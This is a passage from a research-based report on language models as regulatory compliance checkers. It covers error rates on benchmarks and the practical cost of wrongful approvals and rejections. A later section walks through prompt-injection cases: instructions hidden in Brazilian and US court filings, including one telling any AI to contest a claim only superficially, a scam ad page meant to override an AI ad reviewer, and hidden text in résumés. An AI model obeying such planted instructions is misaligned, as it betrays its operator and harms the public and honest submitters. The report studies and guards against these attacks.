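Changing the cut-off can't make a guard use the rule, however. On the bank-account sets and others like them, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because neither received the rule. WildGuard flagged 75% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but at its normal setting it caught 6% of the regulatory violations. Such violations can sound harmless, as in an advert with a false claim about secured loans.

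### Tests on commercial models

The closest tests of leading commercial models use platform policies instead of law. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models the same image under different policies, chosen so that the right answer changed. For example, a medical education policy might allow an image of a naked body that a family service's policy would block. A model got credit for a pair of policies only if it answered correctly under both.

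| Model | Average score on pairs, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which the researchers trained for this task | 72.1 |

People answered 89% of the single questions correctly, which would mean getting about 79% of pairs right if their mistakes were independent. The commercial models fell well short of that, while a small model with the right training came much closer. A model that missed a pair may have ignored the policy, but it may also have misread the image or mixed up the seven policies in the prompt. Reasoning helped here too. It raised the open model Qwen3.5-35B's score from 18.6 to 29.8, but each answer took 13 seconds instead of about a tenth of a second.

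*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models a text conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy of about 20 rules, and asked them to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, as in the nested exceptions of the spacecraft statute.

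The researchers then rewrote the policies using invented concepts, so that knowledge of real safety rules wouldn't help, and GPT-5.5 got 12.9% right. All of these scores are low partly because only an exact list counts as correct, and invented terms would slow a human reader too. But the last drop suggests that the model had relied a good deal on what it already knew about such rules. Most real checkers apply well-known law, so they can use such knowledge, and it is usually correct unless the law has changed.

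### After the law changes

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, models that had to determine for themselves which law applied scored poorly on cases governed by old law. The cases came from nearly 52,000 Chinese civil judgments issued after a new Civil Code replaced older statutes in 2021. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 may still have to apply the old law if, for example, the disputed guarantee dates from 2016. The models were given the facts and claims but no statute, and had to name the applicable provisions and the version of each.

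Between 69% and 94% of the errors, depending on the model, came from applying the new Code where the old law governed. Yet when shown a single provision and asked which version it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, with no hint of the answer, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score from 13% to 50% at medium effort. The same reminder raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 1% to 11% at maximum effort.

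Newer models have a smaller gap between their scores on old-law and new-law cases. For each model, the table shows the effort setting with the best old-law score.

| Model and effort setting | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 41.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 32.3% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, extra high | 26.9% | 69.9% |

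The gap between old-law and new-law cases narrowed partly because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on new-law cases at the medium reasoning setting. With reasoning switched off, it scored 12.4% on old-law cases and 78.8% on new-law cases. At the medium setting, its old-law score was about 29 points higher and its new-law score about 11 points lower.

The study can't show whether the models favoured the Code because it was newer or because they were more familiar with it. The Code had been in force for years by the time these models came out, so it was probably the version they had read most about. Just after a rule changes, the old version is the familiar one, so if familiarity is the cause, a checker would lean towards the repealed rule while firms are still adjusting to the new one.

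Suppose the FCA rewrote its prescribed risk warning and the operator pasted the new wording into the checker's instructions. An advert with the old warning would still look proper, and the model might have learned the old wording as correct during training. To reject the advert, the model would have to apply the supplied wording despite both the advert's appearance and its own training. If it didn't, a platform with thousands of old adverts could get them approved without changing them.

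The operator might not notice the problem from the usual accuracy figure, especially if that figure came from adverts that were lawful under both versions of the rule or unlawful under both. The operator can test for it with adverts that one version allows and the other forbids. This check is closely related to the acceptance test of removing the rule.

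## How often do models approve unlawful content and reject lawful content?

Most studies of compliance checkers report how often a model agrees with an expert, which doesn't separate wrongful approvals from wrongful rejections. In the few studies with enough detail to separate them, the better set-ups approved up to about 20% of unlawful items and rejected 1% to 25% of lawful ones. A low rate for one error often came with a high rate for the other. None of the content in these tests was written to get past the checker.

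### Unlawful speech in Germany

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to incite hatred or call for violence against a protected group in a way that could disturb the public peace. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) tested six models on this offence using 1,000 German social media posts labelled by two paid annotators without legal training. The main test left out the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed. About 80 of the remaining 868 posts were unlawful.

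In the simplest set-up, the model received the name of the offence and the post, and had to answer with one letter, *y* or *n*. In another, the model worked through a checklist, using notes drawn from court decisions and legal commentaries to answer a separate yes-or-no question about each element of the offence. Conventional software then combined the answers. A post counted as unlawful only if it attacked a protected target and could disturb the public peace.

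Von Cossel reports recall, the share of unlawful posts that a model flagged, and precision, the share of flagged posts that were unlawful. The false approval rate is 100% minus recall. The false rejection rate can be estimated from recall, precision and the numbers of lawful and unlawful posts. With the plain question, for example, GPT-4o flagged 91% of the unlawful posts, or about 73. These made up 37% of the posts it flagged, so it must also have flagged about 124 of the 788 lawful posts, or 16%. The table gives approximate percentages calculated this way.

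| Model | Plain question: false approvals | Plain question: false rejections | Checklist: false approvals | Checklist: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 11 | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| o1 | 0 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 25 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5 | 19 | 50 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 20 | 86 | under 1 |

When asked the plain question, the models caught nearly every unlawful post but also rejected about a fifth of the lawful ones. Von Cossel attributes this to models confusing offensive speech with illegal speech, which is much rarer. Explaining the law at length and telling the models to work through it step by step did not help much, and five of the six still rejected 16% to 24% of lawful posts.

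Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. Most models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection of the same law bans. The test counted those as errors because it covered only the first subsection, but a platform might want them flagged.

The checklist sharply reduced false rejections, but most models approved more unlawful posts with it. One wrong "no" on a required element gets the whole post approved, even if the other elements are clearly met. GPT-5 mini made this mistake so often that it approved 86% of unlawful posts with the checklist, although its overall accuracy was 92%.

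Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and Rulemapping is the checklist method being tested. Lay annotators also supplied most of the labels. On a smaller set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o with the checklist caught 8 of the 9 unlawful posts and rejected 5 of the 93 lawful ones. With the long instructions instead, it caught all 9 unlawful posts but rejected 22 lawful ones. Nine unlawful posts are too few to give a precise catch rate, but the tradeoff is the same as in the larger set.

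Models also reject permitted content that resembles prohibited content in areas outside criminal law. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, wrote requests that an employee might send to a company's AI system and had models check them against nine company rules. Many of the permitted requests were written to share keywords with the rules. With all the rules in one prompt, the most accurate of six open models rejected 46% of the permitted requests.

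### Privacy policies and advertisements

Checking privacy policies is closer to routine compliance work, because the law lists what a company must tell its customers. Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, compared GPT-5's answers with their own on four questions about each of 91 policies from online shops operating in Saudi Arabia. The questions were whether the policy said how long the shop keeps personal data, whether it said customers could have their data destroyed, whether it said they could get a copy, and whether it explained how to complain. Answers were "yes", "no" or "other", which mostly covered partial cases.

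The paper reports 82% agreement and sorts the disagreements by direction, which is enough to estimate both error rates. After the researchers corrected four mistakes of their own, GPT-5 was too lenient on 22 of the 216 answers where it could have been (10%) and too strict on 40 of the 179 where it could have been (22%).

Of the 40 answers that were too strict, 31 were to the question of whether customers could request a copy of their data "in a readable and clear format". GPT-5 did not accept policies that promised a copy without mentioning the format, but the researchers had decided that promising a copy was enough. A lawyer could defend either reading, and an operator could fix the problem by rewording the question. Excluding that question, GPT-5 was too strict in 7% of answers and still too lenient in about 10%.

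The lenient answers are more worrying. In six cases GPT-5 accepted a right of "access" or "portability" as a right to a copy. Access includes a copy under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but Saudi law treats access and getting a copy as separate rights. The model seems to have applied the more familiar law, as other models did with China's new Civil Code. GPT-5 also gave one shop partial credit on three of the four questions, although its policy consisted of headings with no text under them.

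*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. The models' F1 scores on Article 13 of the GDPR, which lists what a company must disclose when it collects someone's data, ranged from 85% to 94%. An older specialised tool scored 48%. On a harder task that also covered data obtained from third parties, Gemini with detailed instructions reached 92.9% for both precision and recall, so it missed about 7% of what it should have reported, and about 7% of what it reported was wrong. These figures don't give a false rejection rate, and ten policies is a very small sample.

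Both models did far worse when asked to find any contradiction in a policy. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.2 reported 44 contradictions, of which 4 were real. In one false alarm, it flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company in one place and an American one in another. When the prompt defined "contradiction", the model reported 19, of which 5 were real. The checker in the lending example was told to "name any breach", which is similarly open-ended and could also produce mostly false alarms.

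*ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system for detecting gaps in regulatory compliance. The system missed 17 of the 85 full gaps in its test, or 20%. The researchers also examined why it missed these and 23 partial gaps. In 35% of cases, the regulation implied a duty without stating it outright, and in 29%, the duty could be found only by following three or more cross-references.

Advertising has had a large real-world trial, but no comparable error rates are available. For its trial on alcohol ads, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) gave its model examples from past rulings, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ASA reported that 1% to 3% of the ads appeared to break the rules, but that figure would leave out any breaches the model missed. Research on influencers who hide that a post is an ad suggests that models also reject lawful posts. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations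 for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) recommends calibrating models to flag fewer posts in ambiguous contexts. Its test included 95 posts on which the human annotators had disagreed or been unsure.

### Documents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether a system complies before selling it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make that judgment from technical documents. Such documents are rarely public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about invented systems with eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts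 towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

Six people with legal training, some of them students, then labelled the excerpts, with three people reading each one. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also scored how realistic each excerpt was, with a median realism score of 4 out of 5. Ten models then scored the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article in the prompt.

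The table compares each model with the median of the three experts. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts (%) | Higher (%) | Lower (%) | F1 for approve or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
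| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 0.903 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 10.8 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0.845 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3 | 42.5 | 4.2 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7 | 22.5 | 35.8 | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 40.8 | 0.903 |
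| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 0.796 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 | 0.736 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Five of the ten models scored excerpts higher than the experts did more often than lower, although the prompt asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". The worst was o3 mini, which scored 65 excerpts too high and 2 too low.

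For the last column, Marino and colleagues counted a score of 4 or 5 as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant. They report only F1, which combines the two kinds of error, so the approval rates here are rough estimates. If 43% of excerpts were compliant, matching the share of the experts' individual scores that were 4 or 5, o3 mini approved about half of the non-compliant excerpts and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved at most about 15%. Some of those approvals would be differences of only one point, where the model gave a 4 and the experts gave a 3.

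When Marino and colleagues also removed the articles' text from GPT-4o's prompt, the model's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 and its scores rose further above the experts'. Supplying the law therefore made a difference on this material, unlike in many of the OmniCompliance cases.

The experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect, and Marino and colleagues call this too low for strong conclusions. The widest split was over risk management for a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one unusually harsh and the other unusually generous. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The Act is new and courts have not yet interpreted it, so some of the disagreement may fade.

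As on the split appeals, some models agreed with each other more than with people. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini each scored 42.5% of the excerpts too high, and their kappa with each other was 0.92, higher than either model's kappa with the experts.

High agreement with people can also overstate how well a judge performs. In a 2026 evaluation of whether AI agents break EU law in simulated jobs, a panel of three AI judges matched human annotation 96.7% of the time across more than 3,000 runs. But most of the runs were violations, so a judge that always answered "violation" would also have been right most of the time. The human experts reviewed verdicts the judges had already given, which may have raised agreement. The agreement rate also doesn't separate unlawful runs the judges approved from lawful runs they rejected.

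### What the rates mean for 10,000 submissions

Suppose a checker receives 10,000 submissions, 5% of them unlawful. It approves 10% of the unlawful ones and rejects 5% of the lawful ones, which would be a good result by the standards of the studies above. Then submitters learn to game it, and it approves 60% of the unlawful ones.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful submissions approved | 50 | 300 |
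| Unlawful submissions refused | 450 | 200 |
| Lawful submissions refused | 475 | 475 |
| All refusals | 925 | 675 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 51% | 70% |
| Share of approvals that are unlawful | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Even before anyone games the checker, about half of its refusals are wrong, simply because there are 19 lawful submissions for every unlawful one. If *b* is the base rate, *a* the false approval rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of refusals that are wrong is

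*r*(1 − *b*) / [*r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

If the checker wrongly refused 20% of lawful submissions, a typical rate for the plain question in the German test, it would refuse 1,900 of them. Even if it also refused every unlawful submission, 79% of its refusals would be wrong.

Gaming lets six times as many unlawful submissions through but doesn't change the number of false rejections, which could easily mislead the operator. Refusals drop from 925 to 675, as they would if firms had started to comply. When staff review the refusals, the share they find to be wrong rises from 51% to 70%, so the checker looks too strict. Both changes could wrongly suggest that the operator should loosen the checker.

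### Moving the threshold

Many checkers can produce a score, and the operator chooses the *threshold*, the minimum score a submission needs for approval. On the AIReg-Bench scale, an operator could approve everything that scores 4 or 5, or only the 5s. Any submission that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one, so raising the threshold can't increase false approvals or reduce false rejections.

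Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false approval rate in the ungamed example from 10% to 4% and raises the false rejection rate from 5% to 12%. The checker now approves 20 unlawful submissions instead of 50, and refuses 1,140 lawful ones instead of 475. For each additional unlawful submission it stops, it wrongly refuses about 22 more lawful ones. That might be worthwhile for adverts that could cost people their savings, but not for adverts that leave out the alcohol content of a beer.

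False approvals and false rejections harm different people, and neither group usually chooses the approval threshold. A false approval mostly harms the public, along with honest competitors who lose customers to a firm making false claims. After a false rejection, a small firm without a lawyer may drop a lawful advert because appealing is too much trouble. The operator pays staff to handle appeals, so it has its own reason to loosen the threshold.

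When violations are rare, every cut-off score may produce too many errors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested several detection models and GPT-5.1 on posts in different languages. In every language, full automation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. Lowering the cut-off to catch more hate speech produced many false alarms. Even among the 0.5% of tweets that the models scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group.

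Operators can also shift the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections by changing the prompt, often without measuring the effect. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", its scores went from an average of 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13 above. But their average distance from the experts' scores, in either direction, grew from 0.56 to 0.64. The model became harsher without getting better at telling which documents deserved lower scores. In the spacecraft test, the rewritten prompt pushed Claude Opus 4.6 the other way, towards wrongful approvals.

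The balance between the two errors also depends on the model, as with the guard models that approved nearly everything. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judged responses for human rights violations, Grok, Gemini and Fanar had more missed violations than false alarms, while ChatGPT had more false alarms. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the stricter models in AIReg-Bench, so an operator can't assume that a model strict on one kind of material will be strict on another.

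A better checker makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. In von Cossel's test, the checklist cut Mistral Large's false rejections from 17% to 1%, while its false approvals stayed at 11%. For o1, the checklist cut false rejections from 20% to 2% but raised false approvals from 0% to 18%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### How often human reviewers are wrong

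A checker that approves 10% of unlawful submissions may still be worth using if the staff it replaces approve 15%. Human error rates are therefore the right comparison, but they are even harder to find than model error rates. Researchers usually publish how often two people disagree rather than how often they are wrong.

Disagreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how often people are wrong. The two annotators in the German study disagreed on 13.2% of posts. If every post had a right answer, and both made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong about 7% of the time. The true figure could be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes, since those don't show up as disagreement. On the easier posts, where the annotators had agreed, the six models were wrong 15% to 23% of the time with the plain question and 2% to 10% with the checklist. So the annotators probably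 did better than the models with the plain question, but it's unclear whether they did better than the models with the checklist. The annotators were not lawyers, and the 7% doesn't separate false approvals from false rejections.

People disagree more when the question is more detailed. In *Beyond GDPR* (2026), which examines privacy policies under US state laws, annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a passage was relevant to privacy, but they chose exactly the same set of legal requirements for only 73% of passages.

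On the Saudi privacy policies, GPT-5 did about as well as a second person. The two researchers' kappa with each other was 0.71 before they discussed their answers, and GPT-5's kappa with their final answers was 0.69. Alashwali and Alhuzali found four human mistakes, mostly of a kind that a model can avoid. For instance, they had missed a statement in a 5,930-word policy and another in a policy split across 26 menus that had to be opened one by one. But they rechecked only the answers where GPT-5 had disagreed with them, so any mistake they shared with it is still in the data.

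Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through social media platforms' own systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Neither figure measures how often human reviewers make mistakes, because both include automated decisions and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Also, 99% of moderation decisions in that half-year enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law.

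Appeals also reveal more about false rejections than false approvals. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, accepts disputes about content that a platform has left up, but someone first has to notice the content and object. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook's reply was non-committal, although it already used such measures internally, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

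None of these figures covers the officials who review financial promotions, drug filings or building plans. An agency would first have to measure its own staff's error rates to know whether a model would do better.

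## Have submitters tried to give the reviewing model hidden instructions?

People have hidden instructions to AI systems in court filings, job applications, academic papers and at least one scam advert. No one has shown that the instructions changed a decision in any of the cases below. This is weak evidence that such instructions don't work, because failed attempts are much more likely to come to light than successful ones.

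*Prompt injection* is text in a submission that is meant as an instruction to the model. The submitter wants the model to follow that instruction rather than judge the submission as its operator wants.

### Why a submission can act as an instruction

The lending platform's checker receives its instructions and the advert as one stream of text. The software can label the advert as material to judge, and developers train models to ignore commands in such material. But the labels are also text in that stream, and training makes models less likely to follow the commands without ruling it out. A simple text search for the risk warning doesn't have this weakness, because nothing in the advert can change what the search looks for.

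In a technical note, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, describes the risk of hidden instructions as inherent in models that process material from users or third parties, such as court filings and their attachments (CNJ, 2026).

According to Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, most AI systems extract the characters stored in a file instead of looking at the page, so a file can give the model instructions that a human reader never sees. A reviewer who compares the model's summary with the visible page then can't tell why the summary is so favourable.

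### A petition aimed at AI in Brazil

In an employment case in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, a worker's lawyers hid instructions to AI tools in the opening petition. They instructed any AI to contest the claim, worth about R$842,500, only superficially and not to challenge the documents, regardless of any other commands. Defendants are the ones who contest claims, so the most likely target was an AI tool used by the other side, although the court's own tool would read the same petition.

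Labour courts across Brazil use Galileu, an AI tool that one of the regional labour courts developed. According to that court's statement, which appears in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passages in the petition, warned the user and kept the passages out of the text it went on to process. The judge then examined the passages before acting on the warning.

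Sagin, who heads the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar association, credits the judge with the discovery. He also writes that, judging by public documents, Brazilian courts rely mostly on human review rather than automatic filters. Both accounts could be true, since the judge did look at the text, but the praise for Galileu comes from the court that built it.

On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, which is half the legal maximum. He also referred them to the state bar and to the regional court's disciplinary office. The hidden text had no effect, because the defendant never responded with a defence that it could weaken. The worker's claim partly succeeded anyway. The judge considered the lack of harm when setting the fine, but held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition.

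### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the American case, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Elliott filed documents containing hidden instructions for any AI that read them to side with the plaintiff and treat an earlier ruling by a court clerk as a mistake. No AI reader was involved in the case.

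The court noticed the hidden text because two of the filings had more blank space than Elliott's others. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., was reading the case on paper at the time, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. He did use AI on his own decision, to check his legal authorities and to translate a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection that he cited in support.

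After the court warned against concealed text, Elliott hid more, including on the morning of the hearing. Elliott said the first instructions were an audit of the court's AI and the later messages were jokes. Spader did not find this credible. On 6 August he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, and the lawsuit continues on paper. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

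Elliott defended the audit in an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, arguing that either the court had no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would read it and so confirm that the court was using one. This leaves out the outcome the judge was worried about, in which an AI follows the instruction and nobody notices.

The reporters also asked ChatGPT to decide the motion, and it ruled against Elliott. When they asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but its description of its own reasoning is weak evidence. This was one informal test, and the reporters did not run a copy without the hidden text for comparison. The result fits Sagin's view that advanced models increasingly resist simple injections, though he adds that no system is immune.

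### More cases once courts began to look

Brazilian courts have found many more hidden commands since May. A São Paulo judge ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition against a bank, one of the cases listed in Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026). In Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend a lawyer's penalties of R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). Galileu detected another attempt in Bahia, which led to fines, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

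The first case at Brazil's Supreme Court came in September, when the court's technology office alerted a justice, Cristiano Zanin, to hidden text in an appeal. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, describes more than 400 words that argued the lawyer's side and suggested an outcome. This was closer to a hidden legal argument than to a command. The lawyer admitted hiding the text, and Zanin denied using AI to analyse cases. Zanin and a second justice, Alexandre de Moraes, voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that within a week Moraes had fined a different lawyer R$5,000 for the same practice.

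By November, another of the country's highest courts, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). The court had been looking for them, and the minutes of an August meeting, STJ's *Ata da Reuniao da Comissao de tecnologia* (2026), record that it was already using its AI hardware to analyse prompt injection. A rate can't be calculated without the number of filings the court searched, and the count can't show that the practice is more common in Brazil than in countries whose courts haven't searched.

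### A scam page written for an AI ad reviewer

The case most similar to an attack on a compliance checker involves a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to override an AI ad reviewer's instructions and make it approve the advert. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed the page in December 2025 and described it in detail in March 2026.

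Unit 42's researchers knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad checker in actual use, although a heading in their *Fooling AI Agents* calls this case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. They found the page by monitoring the web, so they could see what its author wanted but not whether any reviewer had approved it. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

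Unit 42 describes most earlier real-world cases as low-impact or anecdotal. They include academic manuscripts in which, according to news reports in July 2025, scientists hid prompts so that an AI reviewer would assess their papers favourably. A scientist who submits a paper is in much the same position as the lending platform.

### One résumé in a hundred

The best figure for how often people try to hide instructions comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. Their detector flagged hidden content that looked deliberate in 2,030 of them, or about 1%.

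The detector flagged 1.19% of the 83,277 résumés in one sample, which came from a system that matches candidates to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. It flagged 0.91% of the 113,405 résumés in the other sample, which came from several providers of applicant-tracking software and went back to July 2019.

The detector first used conventional software to find text in the file that a person would hardly see. GPT-5 then judged whether each passage was an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. A slower detector gave a model images of the pages and the extracted text, and asked it what was missing from the images. The researchers compared the two detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

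| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the two-step detector | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the slower detector | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The 1% comes from the two-step detector alone. About 14% of its flags in this comparison were false alarms, and correcting for them would lower the figure to roughly 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss hidden content. How much it misses is very uncertain, since finding nothing in 100 résumés is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, some 1,800 of the unflagged résumés would have hidden content, compared with about 720 that the two detectors correctly found. The true share could therefore be a few times higher than 1%, but is unlikely to be much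 lower.

The paper's abstract says the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but the data show that the share of résumés using it has recently fallen. In the longer sample, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other sample, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The researchers estimate that the number of such résumés still grew, because the matching system was receiving more résumés overall.

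### Hidden qualifications and hidden commands

In more than 90% of these résumés, the hidden text was professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advert, rather than instructions. Only about 140 contained text written as a command to the model. That is roughly 1 in 1,400 of all the résumés, which is the better figure for prompt injection in the strict sense.

The study didn't test whether hidden qualifications work better than hidden commands, though applicants' preference for qualifications might suggest that they do. The researchers had no record of who got an interview, and they chose not to try the hidden text on live hiring systems. They suggest that qualifications are more reliable because screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and a command may be lost in the process. That is plausible, but applicants may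 also prefer qualifications out of habit. They were already hiding keywords in 2019 to get past ordinary keyword search, and an applicant who gets an interview can't tell which line of the résumé led to it. The researchers also didn't check whether the hidden qualifications were false.

### From job applicants to regulated firms

The hiring data show that people in many ordinary occupations will try hidden text when it takes almost no effort. The data also suggest that a search for commands would miss most of what submitters hide. For example, two of the three general-purpose detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried caught only 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden content.

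The 1% rate doesn't carry over to regulated submissions. A job applicant caught hiding instructions probably loses one opening, while a licensed lender that hides text in a filing gives its regulator written evidence of bad faith, so the rate among such firms may well be lower. But approval can be worth far more to a firm than an interview is to an applicant, and a scammer who can abandon one website and open another risks very little. The rate for paid adverts from unknown sellers could therefore be higher than in hiring.

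Even a small rate of hidden instructions could matter, because the submitters with most reason to use them are those whose content is unlawful. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 submissions are unlawful, and the checker approves 10% of those. Suppose that 1% of all submissions contain hidden instructions, that all 100 of these are unlawful, and that the instructions always work. The checker would then approve those 100 plus 40 of the other 400 unlawful submissions, and its false approval rate would rise from 10% to 28%. If only 1 submission in 1,400 contained hidden instructions, the rate would rise to about 11%. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often the instructions would work on a real checker.

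### Why the known cases are mostly failures

The public record contains only detected attempts, so it doesn't show how many submitters have tried this or how many have succeeded. A successful injection produces an approval that looks like any other, and a person or program that notices hidden text will usually stop it from affecting the result. Galileu's developers say the system blocked the text before processing the petition, so even that case can't show whether the text would have changed the model's output.

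This bias gets worse if an agency's staff look only at the submissions that the checker refuses or flags, because every hidden instruction they find will be one that failed. The agency could keep finding a few clumsy attempts for years and conclude that its model always resists hidden instructions.

Court rulings don't establish whether hidden instructions work, because courts punish the attempt. The judges in Parauapebas and Connecticut didn't need to determine whether hidden text can change a model's output. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) calls the Brazilian cases "only the tip of the iceberg" in its headline. That may be right about the number of attempts, but it is a guess, and it doesn't indicate how many of the undetected attempts worked.

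The résumé study avoids part of the bias because it searched old files whether or not the applicant had succeeded, but it lacked the decisions. An agency has both the files and the decisions, so it could search the submissions its checker approved, remove any hidden text, and run them through the checker again to see which decisions change.

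## Can assurances and arguments in a submission change the verdict?

A submitter can influence a checker with text that anyone can see. Most of the hidden text in the résumé study listed qualifications rather than commands, and the applicants could have written the same words in ordinary type. The lending platform could likewise state in its advert that the promotion is balanced, that its lenders can afford to lose their money, or that some regulation exempts it from the risk warning. If such a statement is true, the checker may need to know it.

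Models do change their verdicts in response to lines like these. How often depends on the model, what the line asserts, and whether anyone argues the other side.

### Compliance phrases added to crypto adverts

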